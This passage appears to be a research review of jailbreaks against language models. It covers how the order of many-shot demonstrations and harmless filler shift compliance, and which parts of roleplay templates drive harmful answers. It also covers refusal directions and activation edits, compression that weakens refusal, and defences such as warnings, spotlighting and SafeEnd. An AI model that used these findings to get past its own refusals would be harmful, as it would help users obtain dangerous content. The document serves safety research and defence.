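Dai and Patel also arranged 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations in five ways. On Gemma, Llama and OLMo, compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last, just before the request. Alternating or shuffling the two kinds gave intermediate results. Compliance was lowest when the harmful demonstrations came first or sat between two blocks of harmless ones. Moving the harmful demonstrations from first to last raised compliance by about 35 points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo. On GPT-OSS, the order changed compliance by no more than 2 points.

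The first and middle positions gave nearly the same result, so the effect seems to depend on whether harmful demonstrations appear close to the request. This was especially clear on Gemma with 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations. Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when the harmful ones came last and between 22% and 32% in the other orders, compared with 22.4% for plain requests. The pattern had exceptions. With 48 harmful and 16 harmless demonstrations, Gemma complied slightly more often when the two kinds alternated (72.5%) than when the harmful ones came last (68.3%).

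A theory that adds up the evidence from each demonstration cannot explain the order effect unless it gives more weight to later demonstrations, because an unweighted sum is the same in any order. The order effect also matters for interpreting the estimates of b2. The regression data came from contexts with the harmless demonstrations first, where they probably had the least influence, so dilution may be stronger in other arrangements. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes a defence that appends a single example of a refusal.

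People testing a model need to report the order of the demonstrations as well as their number, because a difference of 35 points between two arrangements of the same text is larger than many of the differences papers report between models.

### Training stages and copied formats

OLMo's developers published versions of the model from several stages of its training, so Dai and Patel could see when its response to harmless demonstrations changed. The first version had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The second had also gone through direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the better of two answers. The final version had then gone through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

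| OLMo-3.1-32B version | b2 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.092 | Amplification |
| After preference optimisation | −0.011 | Not significant |
| Final model | −0.012 | Not significant |

In the first version of the model, 32 harmless demonstrations multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.38, which would raise a compliance rate of 50% to 58%. This effect disappeared after preference optimisation and did not return. One explanation is that refusal in the early model was part of a general tendency to be more or less cooperative, and that preference optimisation separated the two.

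The comparison covers only one model family, and the training data changed along with the method. It cannot show whether preference optimisation or the examples used at that stage removed the amplification. Repeating the test on other model families is difficult because few developers release intermediate versions.

Models also differed in how often they copied from the demonstrations when they refused. Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same short phrase and checked whether the models used it too. With a neutral opening, Llama copied the phrase in 86.9% of its refusals, so it was still learning from the context when it refused. Gemma almost never copied the opening when it refused. When the phrase signalled agreement, Gemma used it in 52.1% of its compliant answers but only 0.1% of its refusals.

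The agreeable phrase also changed the compliance rate, raising it by 9 to 16 points on Llama and OLMo but lowering it by 19 to 23 points on Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase made Gemma more cautious or disrupted how it normally writes compliant answers.

### Filler that weakens refusal

An earlier study appears to show the reverse of dilution. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled the contexts of six Llama and Qwen models with up to 128,000 tokens of material, including harmful exchanges, harmless exchanges, an equal mixture of the two, essays and meaningless placeholder text. They concluded that an attack's success depended mainly on the length of the context and that the harmfulness of the examples had little effect.

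Their best evidence that context length matters more than the number of harmful exchanges comes from contexts of equal length that contain different numbers of them. On Llama-3.1-70B at about 128,000 tokens, the attack success rate was 88.3% with 128 long exchanges, 84.8% with 512 medium ones and 80.0% with 2,048 short ones, so a sixteenfold difference in the number of exchanges had little effect.

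The results for different kinds of content are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. These are the success rates for Llama-3.1-70B with exchanges averaging about 250 tokens each:

| Type of exchange | 8 exchanges | 64 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4.0% | 1.3% | 4.0% | 84.8% |
| Half harmful, half harmless | 29.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| Harmless | 89.5% | 33.0% | 0.0% | 33.1% |
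| Meaningless | 60.5% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% |

With no exchanges, the success rate was about 3%. Eight harmless exchanges raised it to 89.5%, while eight harmful ones of about the same total length left it at 4.0%. Content therefore had a large effect at that length, but in the opposite direction from what one would expect. The success rate fell almost to zero by 256 exchanges, then jumped again near the end of the context window, the maximum length the model accepts.

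All these tests began with a roleplay instruction designed to jailbreak the model. This attack mostly failed on its own, but adding harmless exchanges somehow made it work. Kim and colleagues did not test harmless exchanges after an ordinary instruction, so their results don't show whether the exchanges weaken refusal without the roleplay instruction.

Safety training may explain why harmful exchanges had less effect than harmless ones. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot jailbreaking, so the model may have learned to treat a series of harmful exchanges as a warning sign. Results from Llama-3.1-8B before instruction tuning support this explanation. Harmful exchanges made that version more likely to comply, but it resisted attacks with harmless ones. The finished model was better at resisting attacks with harmful exchanges and worse at resisting those with harmless ones.

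### Whether the two studies conflict

Dai and Patel found that harmless examples reduced compliance or barely changed it in finished models, while Kim and colleagues found large increases. But the experiments differed in several ways:

| | Dai and Patel | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Four, from 8B to 32B parameters | Six, from 3B to 72B parameters |
| Jailbreak instruction | None | A roleplay instruction in every test of content |
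| Longest context | 128 demonstrations, about 64,000 tokens at most | About 128,000 tokens |
| Test requests | 1,404, including some that models answer when asked plainly | 50, after removing any that models answered when asked plainly |
| Judge | WildGuard | GPT-4o |

The 64,000-token figure is an estimate based on the 2,000-character limit and about four characters per token.

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both studies tested. In Dai and Patel's tests, it answered 33.8% of the plain requests, and harmless demonstrations counteracted the harmful ones. Kim and colleagues found that the roleplay instruction alone worked on 2% of requests. Adding eight harmless exchanges raised this to 22%, but adding 128 lowered it to zero. The studies found different effects, but they also used different attacks. Harmless examples may weaken harmful ones by giving the model another pattern to follow,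 yet help a roleplay instruction by making the conversation look normal. Neither study tested that explanation.

The choice of requests probably matters too. In Kim and colleagues' tests, harmful exchanges after an ordinary instruction had no effect on Llama-3.1-8B, and the success rate was zero at every number of exchanges from 1 to 512. But Dai and Patel found that harmful demonstrations raised the same model's compliance. Their set included borderline requests, and demonstrations may change a model's response to those but not to clearly harmful ones.

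Context length explains another part of the difference. The late jump on Llama-3.1-70B happened between about 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, beyond the range that Dai and Patel tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attack's success rate similarly jumped from 10% with 256 harmful exchanges to 92% with 512, even after an ordinary instruction. A sharp change so close to the limit of the context window may reflect a general failure to handle very long inputs rather than anything specific to safety.

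Both studies' judges measured something close to compliance, which can include useless answers. WildGuard separated refusals from all other responses. GPT-4o labelled answers safe or unsafe, but its instructions were to consider whether the model had accepted the request and to treat agreement as probably harmful. Kim and colleagues reported 96% accuracy for their judge, but they tested it on question-and-answer pairs from existing datasets. That test does not establish how accurately it judges the output of a model that is performing poorly with 128,000 tokens of context.

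The studies do not directly contradict each other, because neither ran the other's main experiment. Kim and colleagues' data also contain something like dilution. On Qwen2.5-14B, the roleplay instruction worked on 35% of requests by itself, 59% with two harmless exchanges and none with 128. They also tested one commercial model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its safety filters off. Two copies of a single harmless exchange raised the success rate from 13% to 28.5%, but 512 copies lowered it to 3%.

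The effect of harmless text on refusal therefore depends on the model, the amount of text and the attack it accompanies. Dai and Patel raise the possibility of using harmless demonstrations as a defence, but the roleplay results are a reason for caution. Adding harmless examples to every prompt might reduce the effect of planted demonstrations while making some roleplay templates stronger. An experiment that tested both kinds of attack with the same harmless and meaningless filler, at matched lengths, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

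It is also unclear how far the findings apply to current commercial systems. Apart from the small test on Gemini 1.5 Pro, the mixed-context experiments used open models, and none included the filters that companies add to their products.

### Real conversations and planted ones

A model that resists planted demonstrations can still become more likely to comply over a long conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) used a simulated user who kept pursuing a harmful goal after the model refused. Every model became more likely to comply as the conversation went on, including GPT-OSS-20B, which barely reacted to demonstrations in Dai and Patel's tests.

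The model's own replies may explain the difference. In a real conversation, if the model partly complies with a request, that reply stays in the context and can make it more likely to comply again. Dai and Patel prepared the answers in their demonstrations beforehand, using a version of GPT-OSS-20B with its refusals removed. But the simulated user also applied pressure and could switch to more indirect wording, so the experiment with that user does not isolate the effect of the accumulated text.

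### Compressing the context

The experiments so far have changed the text in the context, but how the model receives the same text can also affect refusal. Long inputs take a lot of compute to process. Context compression reduces this by using a separate model, called an encoder, to turn the text into a smaller set of vectors that the main model processes instead of tokens. Developers train these encoders to preserve enough information to reconstruct the original text or to perform well on ordinary tasks.

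*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tested two types of encoder on four small open models. One always produces the same number of vectors, and the other produces more for longer text. The study compared refusal rates with and without compression on harmful requests from HarmBench, with no jailbreak template.

| Model | Type of encoder | Refused as text | Refused when compressed |
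|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Fixed length | 99.0% | 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | Fixed length | 57.5% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Variable length | 84.0% | 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | Variable length | 28.5% | 23.5% |

Refusal fell in every case, though only slightly for Mistral-7B v0.3, which refused few requests to begin with. The same happened on AdvBench and on a set of requests that Nguyen and Lin created.

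They then looked for the cause in the activations of the two models with the fixed-length encoder. For each layer, they used uncompressed requests to find the direction associated with refusal. Harmful requests that the model refused as text had high values along that direction, but the values fell sharply when the same requests were compressed. This fits the earlier evidence that recognising harm and refusing are separable. The encoder can preserve a request's meaning without preserving the features that trigger a refusal, because its training doesn't reward keeping them.

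Nguyen and Lin also tried to restore the missing signal by adding a refusal direction to the compressed vectors, mainly those that a small classifier flagged as unsafe. At the highest strength they tested, Mistral-7B v0.2 refused 57.5% of the HarmBench requests, the same rate as without compression, and refusals of harmless requests stayed near zero. Without the classifier, the correction caused substantial over-refusal, especially on Llama-2-7B.

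The experiment is a stress test because Nguyen and Lin compressed the entire request. In normal use, a system compresses a long document and leaves the user's question as text, so refusals could fall by less. The automatic judge also recorded only whether the model refused, so some of the lost refusals may be harmless or irrelevant answers given because the model misread the compressed request.

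## Experiments that add and remove parts of a roleplay template

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) added and removed parts of a roleplay template while keeping the harmful request the same, to test which parts make a model comply. They also measured and edited the models' activations to see what the parts change inside a model.

### Four templates and their harmless twins

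Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four roleplay templates and divided each into three parts:

- The persona comes before the request and gives the model a role and an assignment.
- The scenario surrounds the request and presents it as part of a situation.
- The closing instructions come after the request and set the task, the rules and the form of the answer.

The researchers took 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and 400 from HarmBench. For each one they wrote a harmless twin with the same topic, grammar and type of output but no harmful goal. If a model responds differently to the two, the topic or phrasing is unlikely to be the reason. Nobody outside the team checked the twins, and the team later found two faulty ones in the AdvBench set, one of which was still harmful.

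Complete templates sharply reduced refusal in all four models. These figures are averages over the four templates:

| Model | AdvBench, plain | AdvBench, in template | HarmBench, plain | HarmBench, in template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.9% | 5.9% | 54.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 4.2% | 41.0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.5% | 5.7% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.4% | 0.0% | 69.8% | 0.0% |

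Refusal rates ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% across the models with plain prompts, and from 0% to 10.4% with templated prompts. For Llama and the two Qwen models, the plain prompts included a short system message with an instruction to be a helpful assistant, and the templated prompts did not. Their figures therefore combine the effect of adding the template with the effect of removing that message. Gemma does not support system messages, so its two conditions differ only in the template. Its refusals also fell sharply, so the missing message is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

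The starting rates also depend on the judge. For every model except Qwen3, these figures come from a program that matched phrases. When a language model judged a new set of answers to about half of the AdvBench requests, Gemma's refusal rate for plain requests was 98.8%, compared with 52.7% under phrase matching.

### All eight combinations

The main experiment avoids the system-message problem because each model had the same system-message setting in every condition. Including or omitting each of the three parts gives eight prompts, one of which is the plain request. Chowdhury and colleagues ran all eight on 257 pairs from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench. A language model sorted the answers into refusals, harmful compliance and everything else. Harmful compliance means concrete help towards a harmful aim, so its rate corresponds to the attack success rate.

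The averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 were:

| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% | 16.7% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |
| Persona and closing instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% | 10.5% |
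| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% | 15.4% |

A single part raised harmful compliance by only 4 to 13 points, while any two together raised it by 37 to 52.

Two parts interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. In the table, the scenario alone adds 5.4 points to the plain rate of 13.9%, and the closing instructions alone add 12.5. Without an interaction, the rate with both parts would be 13.9 + 5.4 + 12.5 = 31.8%. The actual rate was 65.8%, so the interaction adds 34 points, about twice as much as the two separate effects combined.

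The averages over all four models, including Qwen3, are similar. Without a persona, adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona when both were present raised it by another 12.4. The interaction between scenario and closing instructions was +35.0 points without a persona and −9.2 with one. The change of sign makes sense because the persona plus either of the other parts already produced a high rate, so the last part had less room to raise it.

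### Why testing one part alone misleads

On the three models, the persona alone raised harmful compliance by 3.7 points, but adding the same text when the scenario was already present raised it by 31.2 points. Testing only the persona could therefore lead a researcher to underestimate its effect. The effects of the three parts tested alone add up to 21.6 points, less than a third of the complete template's 66.3.

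Removing one part at a time from the complete template also misstates the parts' contributions, this time by overcounting them. Harmful compliance falls by 14.4 points without the persona, 29.3 without the scenario and 29.7 without the closing instructions. These drops add up to 73.4 points, more than the whole effect. Averaging each part's contribution over the six possible orders of adding them divides the effect more fairly, with about 15 points for the persona, 24 for the scenario and 27 for the closing instructions.

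The same numbers suggest that a defence against only one part would be weak. Even if it removed that part perfectly, the other two would still lead the model to give harmful answers to at least half of the requests.

Measuring only refusals would also have missed a difference in harmful compliance. The models refused 23.6% of requests with a persona and scenario and 23.7% with a scenario and closing instructions, but harmful compliance was 50.5% with the persona and scenario and 65.8% with the scenario and closing instructions. With the persona and scenario, more of the answers were neither refusals nor harmful help.

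The experiment has two main weaknesses. First, each part is a block of text containing several elements. Second, none of the eight prompts replaced a part with neutral text of the same length, so some of the effect could come from the extra length.

The labels are also uncertain. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 answers as doubtful, most of which it had counted as harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues recalculated the effects as if every doubtful or "other" label were wrong in the least favourable way. Adding the scenario to the closing instructions would still raise harmful compliance by at least 9.9 points, and adding the closing instructions to the scenario would raise it by at least 17.9. But the effect of adding the persona to both could change sign, and so could the two interactions. The errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction, so the interaction of +35.0 is probably real,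 though its size is less certain than the statistical interval of 32.9 to 37.0 suggests.

### The refusal direction

The internal measurements build on the refusal direction introduced earlier. At each layer of a model, a token's activations form a list of thousands of numbers, which defines a point in a space with as many dimensions. A direction in that space can correspond to a property of the text.

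In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) took a model's average activations over 128 harmful requests and subtracted its average over 128 harmless ones. They repeated this at every layer and at each of the formatting tokens between the request and the answer, then kept the resulting direction that best controlled refusal on separate requests. In 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this direction suppressed refusal and adding it induced refusal, even when one model was asked to list the health benefits of yoga.

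This method doesn't show what the direction represents. Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the difference between the averages could represent harm, refusal or both. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the name "refusal direction" describes the direction's effect, and that the direction might represent a concept such as danger.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

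To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the request, the activations for answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, just before the answer, they resembled those for other requests that the model answers. The model seems to encode harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal slightly later.

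The two positions also give different directions. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama 2 these directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means they are the same and 0 means they are at right angles.

Pushing a model's activations along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse, so the team needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing along the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

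In an online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. The researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by making the model produce words associated with refusal. This is supported by one of their own examples, in which a push along the refusal direction changed the model's answer about whether a bomb-making request was harmful from a correct "Certainly" to an incorrect "No". The test is good evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction represents a decision to decline.

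Even a measurement taken at the request may reflect more than harmfulness. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) argues that an internal harm score mixes the model's judgement of a request with its plan to refuse. Both depend on many of the same features of the request, so researchers cannot tell from the score how much each contributes.

### Measuring the signal inside a roleplay template

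Chowdhury and colleagues used a similar method to see what a template does to these signals. They first took the difference between the average activations for plain harmful requests and for their plain harmless twins. Call this difference r. They then put both requests in a template and took the difference again. Call this one d. The projection score measures how much of the original difference remains:

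score = (d · r) / (r · r)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. A score of 1 means the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

Suppose r is (10, 0) and d is (2, 3), using two dimensions instead of thousands. The score is (2 × 10 + 3 × 0) / (10 × 10 + 0 × 0) = 20/100, or 0.2. The difference has shrunk to about 36% of its original length and changed direction, and both changes lower the score.

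The researchers calculated the score at the tokens of the request and at the tokens that mark the start of the answer, the last ones the model reads before it begins to write. They included only requests that the model refused when plain, and separated those it still refused inside the template from those it did not. These are the AdvBench results for the last quarter of each model's layers:

| Model | Request, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal lost | Start of answer, refusal kept |
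|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.76 | 0.07 | No cases |

In the three models that still refused some requests, the score for requests they no longer refused was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the start of the answer. The models still responded differently to harmful and harmless requests while processing them, but much less of that difference remained by the start of the answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation". They also found it on HarmBench, and in Llama-3.1-70B with one of the templates.

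The two positions differ partly because these models process text from left to right, so closing instructions that come after the request cannot change the activations at the request. This partly guarantees the high score at the request, so that score does not prove that the template blocked a signal on its way to the answer.

The comparison between lost and kept refusals is more informative because both scores are measured at the same position. The score was consistently lower when refusal was lost, even when the researchers used a common reference direction and left out templates with few kept refusals. But when the models still refused, the score was only about 0.3, far below its value for plain requests. A weak signal at the start of the answer therefore makes compliance more likely but does not guarantee it.

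### Edits that restored refusal

A weak signal could accompany compliance without causing it. To test for a cause, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the prompt unchanged and edited the activations at the start of the answer. When they added back the difference that the template had removed, refusal rose to 100% in some settings. But they built and tested these edits on the same requests and reported the best settings. On AdvBench, the best edit to Qwen3 raised refusal by 99.2 points under one template but only 0.2 under another.

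A stricter test used one set of requests to build the edits and another 258 AdvBench pairs to evaluate them. The prompts contained the scenario and closing instructions but no persona. The edit moved the activations towards their average value without the scenario. These are the changes in percentage points, averaged over two templates and two layers that the researchers edited separately:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Refusal of harmful requests | Refusal of harmless requests |
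|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −54.5 | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −71.7 | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −36.5 | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | −13.2 | +13.9 | +0.3 |

The edit to Gemma did best on harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse 88.6% of harmless ones, so it did not restore the model's ability to tell the two apart. The edit to Qwen3 caused almost no extra refusals of harmless requests, but it also did little to increase refusals of harmful ones. These edits show that activations at the start of the answer can control refusal, but they are not a ready-made defence.

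The evaluation requests were also not entirely new. For Llama, 230 of the 258 pairs had appeared in the team's earlier analyses, which could have influenced where the researchers looked. The results show that the effects persist across requests, but the evaluation was not a fully independent test.

Another problem is that the models handled harmless requests badly before any edit. With the scenario and closing instructions from one template, Llama gave useful help in only 14.3% of its answers to harmless requests, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The judge labelled 31.4% as harmful help. Chowdhury and colleagues could not tell whether the template had led Llama to answer harmless requests with harmful content or the judge had mistaken ordinary security advice for harmful help. If the judge was at fault, it may have overstated harmful compliance elsewhere too.

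### A more selective edit in Llama

Using one template, the team also looked for smaller parts of Llama that carry the scenario's effect, concentrating on attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each request, they replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer with the outputs those heads had produced without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points and refusal rose by 62.8, while refusal of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads that included none of these three did not have this effect.

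This edit is far more selective than the average push, perhaps because it uses activations from the same request. But it would be hard to use as a defence, since the system would have to identify the scenario and process the prompt again without it. It is also hard to know whether the edit preserves useful help, because the harmless answers are of low quality.

The heads explain only part of the scenario's effect. When the researchers did the reverse, and inserted the heads' outputs from a prompt with the scenario into a prompt without one, harmful compliance rose by only 20.5 points. They could not establish what the heads do. They tested one proposed function, but the results changed with the wording of the instructions. They also looked for later components that the heads act through, and found none that mattered more than the controls.

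The experiments show that these heads, and the activations at the start of the answer, influence refusal. They do not trace a complete path from the template to the response, or show whether the edits work by changing the signal that the projection score measures.

### Evidence from an internal persona

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with activations under opposite instructions. Adding this direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations reduced refusal from 97.4% to 1.6%. However, only 42.2% of the answers were clear bypasses of refusal, and 56.2% were incoherent or otherwise degraded.

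Zhong and Li then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction. Adding it at an early layer did not help, but adding it at late layers raised refusal to between 43% and 66%. They concluded that the model still computes a refusal but that the persona prevents the model from expressing it.

Removing the persona direction at layer 20 restored refusal to 96.8%. This is the most striking result, but it is weaker than it looks because the direction was also added at layer 20, so removing it there largely cancelled the addition. Removing it at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9%, which is better evidence that the direction still matters at that layer.

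A strong push along an internal direction shows how a compliant persona can affect refusal if the model adopts it fully. A paragraph that assigns a role may not produce that state without a scenario or closing instructions to support it, which could explain why the persona alone had only a small effect in the eight-way experiment.

### How far the explanation extends

Roleplay's effect on the two signals does not carry over to every template family. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured successful attacks of three kinds on Llama-3.1-8B:

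| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Present | Suppressed |
| Reworded request | Suppressed | Present |
| Request disguised as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona result agrees with the findings on roleplay. The reworded requests are harder to explain, because the model complied even though the refusal signal was present. Either that signal is not enough for refusal, or the direction does not measure refusal accurately for these prompts.

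Zhang and colleagues point out that a model that recognises harm but fails to act on it needs a stronger link between recognition and refusal, which the training method proposed by Chua and colleagues aims to build. A model that no longer recognises harm instead needs better or broader safety data. Refusal rates look the same in both cases. Zhang and colleagues tried to use a probe to tell the cases apart for disguised requests, but withdrew the result because the probe was not reliable enough.

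A single direction is probably also too simple an account of refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes separate directions for different categories of requests that a model should decline. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that, in OLMo-3, as more moral information was transferred between the activations for paired prompts, the effect on the model's judgement rose from 0.05 to 0.66 on the paper's scale, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.24. Refusal in this model therefore seems to draw on only part of what the model represents about harm.

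In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) studied four models that reason before answering. They generated several chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and several answers from each chain. In all four models, answers to the same prompt varied much less once the reasoning was fixed, so part of the decision to refuse happens during the reasoning. Removing a refusal direction also worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically reduced performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

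Chowdhury and colleagues repeated their behavioural tests on Qwen3 with reasoning turned on. The model complied with 91.1% of harmful AdvBench requests and 87.9% of harmful HarmBench requests placed inside the templates, so reasoning gave little protection. The signal at the start of the answer was again weak, but they measured it before the reasoning began, so they could not see how the decision developed afterwards.

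## Defences that change the input text

A defender can change the text of a prompt without retraining the model or having access to its internals. Companies that rent a model over the internet can therefore use these defences, although they cannot edit the model's activations. They can add a warning or examples of refusals, and they can block or reword a suspicious prompt. Added text helps only if the model follows it while also reading the attacker's text.

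### Reminders and warnings

A safety reminder is a fixed instruction that software adds to every message before the model reads it. Self-Reminder, a common version, adds a sentence before the user's request that tells the model to answer responsibly, and a sentence after it that repeats the point. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of jailbreak detection, reproduces its wording and uses the method as a baseline.

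Spotlighting puts markers around a passage and tells the model, in the system prompt, to treat everything between them as data, not instructions. The method came from work on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that the user wants the model to read (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026, *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*). In a jailbreak, the user's whole message is the attack, so the markers have to go around all of it.

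Anil and colleagues tested warnings as a defence against many-shot jailbreaking of Claude 2.0. They added a paragraph before the prompt saying that the question might be a trick, and a one-line reminder after it. For requests about deception with 205 demonstrations, the attack success rate fell from 61% to 2%. They did not measure how the warnings affected responses to harmless requests.

Anil and colleagues' summary on Anthropic's website gives the same two figures but describes the approach as "classification and modification of the prompt". The full paper mentions no classifier in this test, and the user's own words were left unchanged. The result is therefore good evidence that warnings help, at least on one model and one category of request, but not that rewriting prompts does.

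### Examples of refusals

In-context refusals use the same mechanism as planted demonstrations, but in the defender's favour. The defender pairs harmful questions with refusals and puts the pairs before the incoming prompt. The model should then pick up the pattern of refusing.

Anil and colleagues tested this defence by adding 20 questions to the prompt, each followed by Claude 2.0's refusal. This lowered the success rate of the same 205-demonstration attack only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might have helped, but the researchers thought it impractical to keep enlarging the defence to match the size of the attack.

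### Filters, rewriting and ranking

A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a prompt of T tokens, where p_t is the probability that the model gave to token t after reading the earlier ones:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p_t)

If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of one in four, the prompt's perplexity is 4, and if the probability is one in a thousand, the perplexity is 1,000. The defender picks a threshold and rejects any prompt with a higher perplexity. This works against the unreadable strings that automated searches produce. Roleplay scripts and planted demonstrations are ordinary prose, so a threshold low enough to catch them would also block many normal prompts.

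Other filters look for known phrases, or compare a prompt's meaning with a database of past attacks. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, February 2026) tested both kinds on six small open models. It also tested a stricter system prompt, a vote among several answers, and a second model that checked the answer. Each defence faced 74 long, structured jailbreaks. The phrase filter did worst overall. With it in place, Llama-3.2-3B still gave harmful answers to about 42% of the prompts. The answer check did best on every model.

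Jaiswal and colleagues concluded that light defences stop simple attacks but fail against long prompts that build up a chain of reasoning. This is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate length. The undefended models received a different and generally simpler set of 73 jailbreaks, so the comparison does not measure each defence's effect. For example, without a defence, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B gave a harmful answer to one of the 73 prompts; with voting, it did so for roughly 13% to 15% of the harder prompts. The study also reports no results for harmless prompts, which are especially important for evaluating a phrase filter.

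Another defence uses a second model to paraphrase the user's message, and the main model sees only the paraphrase. This can disrupt an attack that depends on an exact string of characters, but an accurate paraphrase preserves any harmful request in the message. Bayoumi and colleagues used Mistral-7B to paraphrase 300 requests from HarmBench. The attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 13.7% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 34.0% to 31.3% on Qwen2.5-7B.

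Rewriting every prompt can distort harmless ones, so a defender may prefer to rewrite only those that look suspicious. Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier to choose which prompts to paraphrase and spotlight. The classifier labelled 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The researchers then dropped the classifier and protected every prompt.

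Goal prioritisation usually means instructing the model to put safety ahead of helpfulness when the two conflict. The trial described next instead used the name for a method in which the model generates five candidate answers and ranks them, so its results may not apply to the usual method.

### One refused example after the request

*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, from May 2026, introduces a defence called SafeEnd. SafeEnd leaves the user's prompt unchanged, including any planted material, and adds one short example after the request. In the example, a user asks how to get around a system's security checks and the assistant declines. SafeEnd uses the same example for every model and every prompt, including harmless ones.

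The researchers tested SafeEnd on four models with requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. They used four attacks that rely on context:

- Many-shot jailbreaking.
- PANDAS, a strengthened version of many-shot jailbreaking.
- Crescendo, which escalates gradually over several turns.
- X-teaming, in which AI agents carry on an adversarial conversation with the model.

A guard model, LlamaGuard-3, judged the answers. For comparison, the team ran three older text defences on the same attacks, and two methods, MTSA and MUSE, that train the model further. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the eight combinations of attack and request set:

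| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 68.3% | 40.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| In-context refusals | 66.5% | 38.6% | 45.7% | 38.7% |
| Goal prioritisation | 63.6% | 36.0% | 44.8% | 37.1% |
| MTSA (training) | 33.3% | 18.8% | Not tested | Not tested |
| MUSE (training) | 30.3% | 17.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
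| SafeEnd | 2.3% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

The paper's text gives SafeEnd's average on Llama as 2.8%, but the eight figures in its results table average 2.3%, a difference too small to matter. On Llama, the older text defences lowered the average by 8 to 13 points, the training methods by more than 40, and SafeEnd by about 74. On the two commercial models, the older defences lowered it by less than 3 points.

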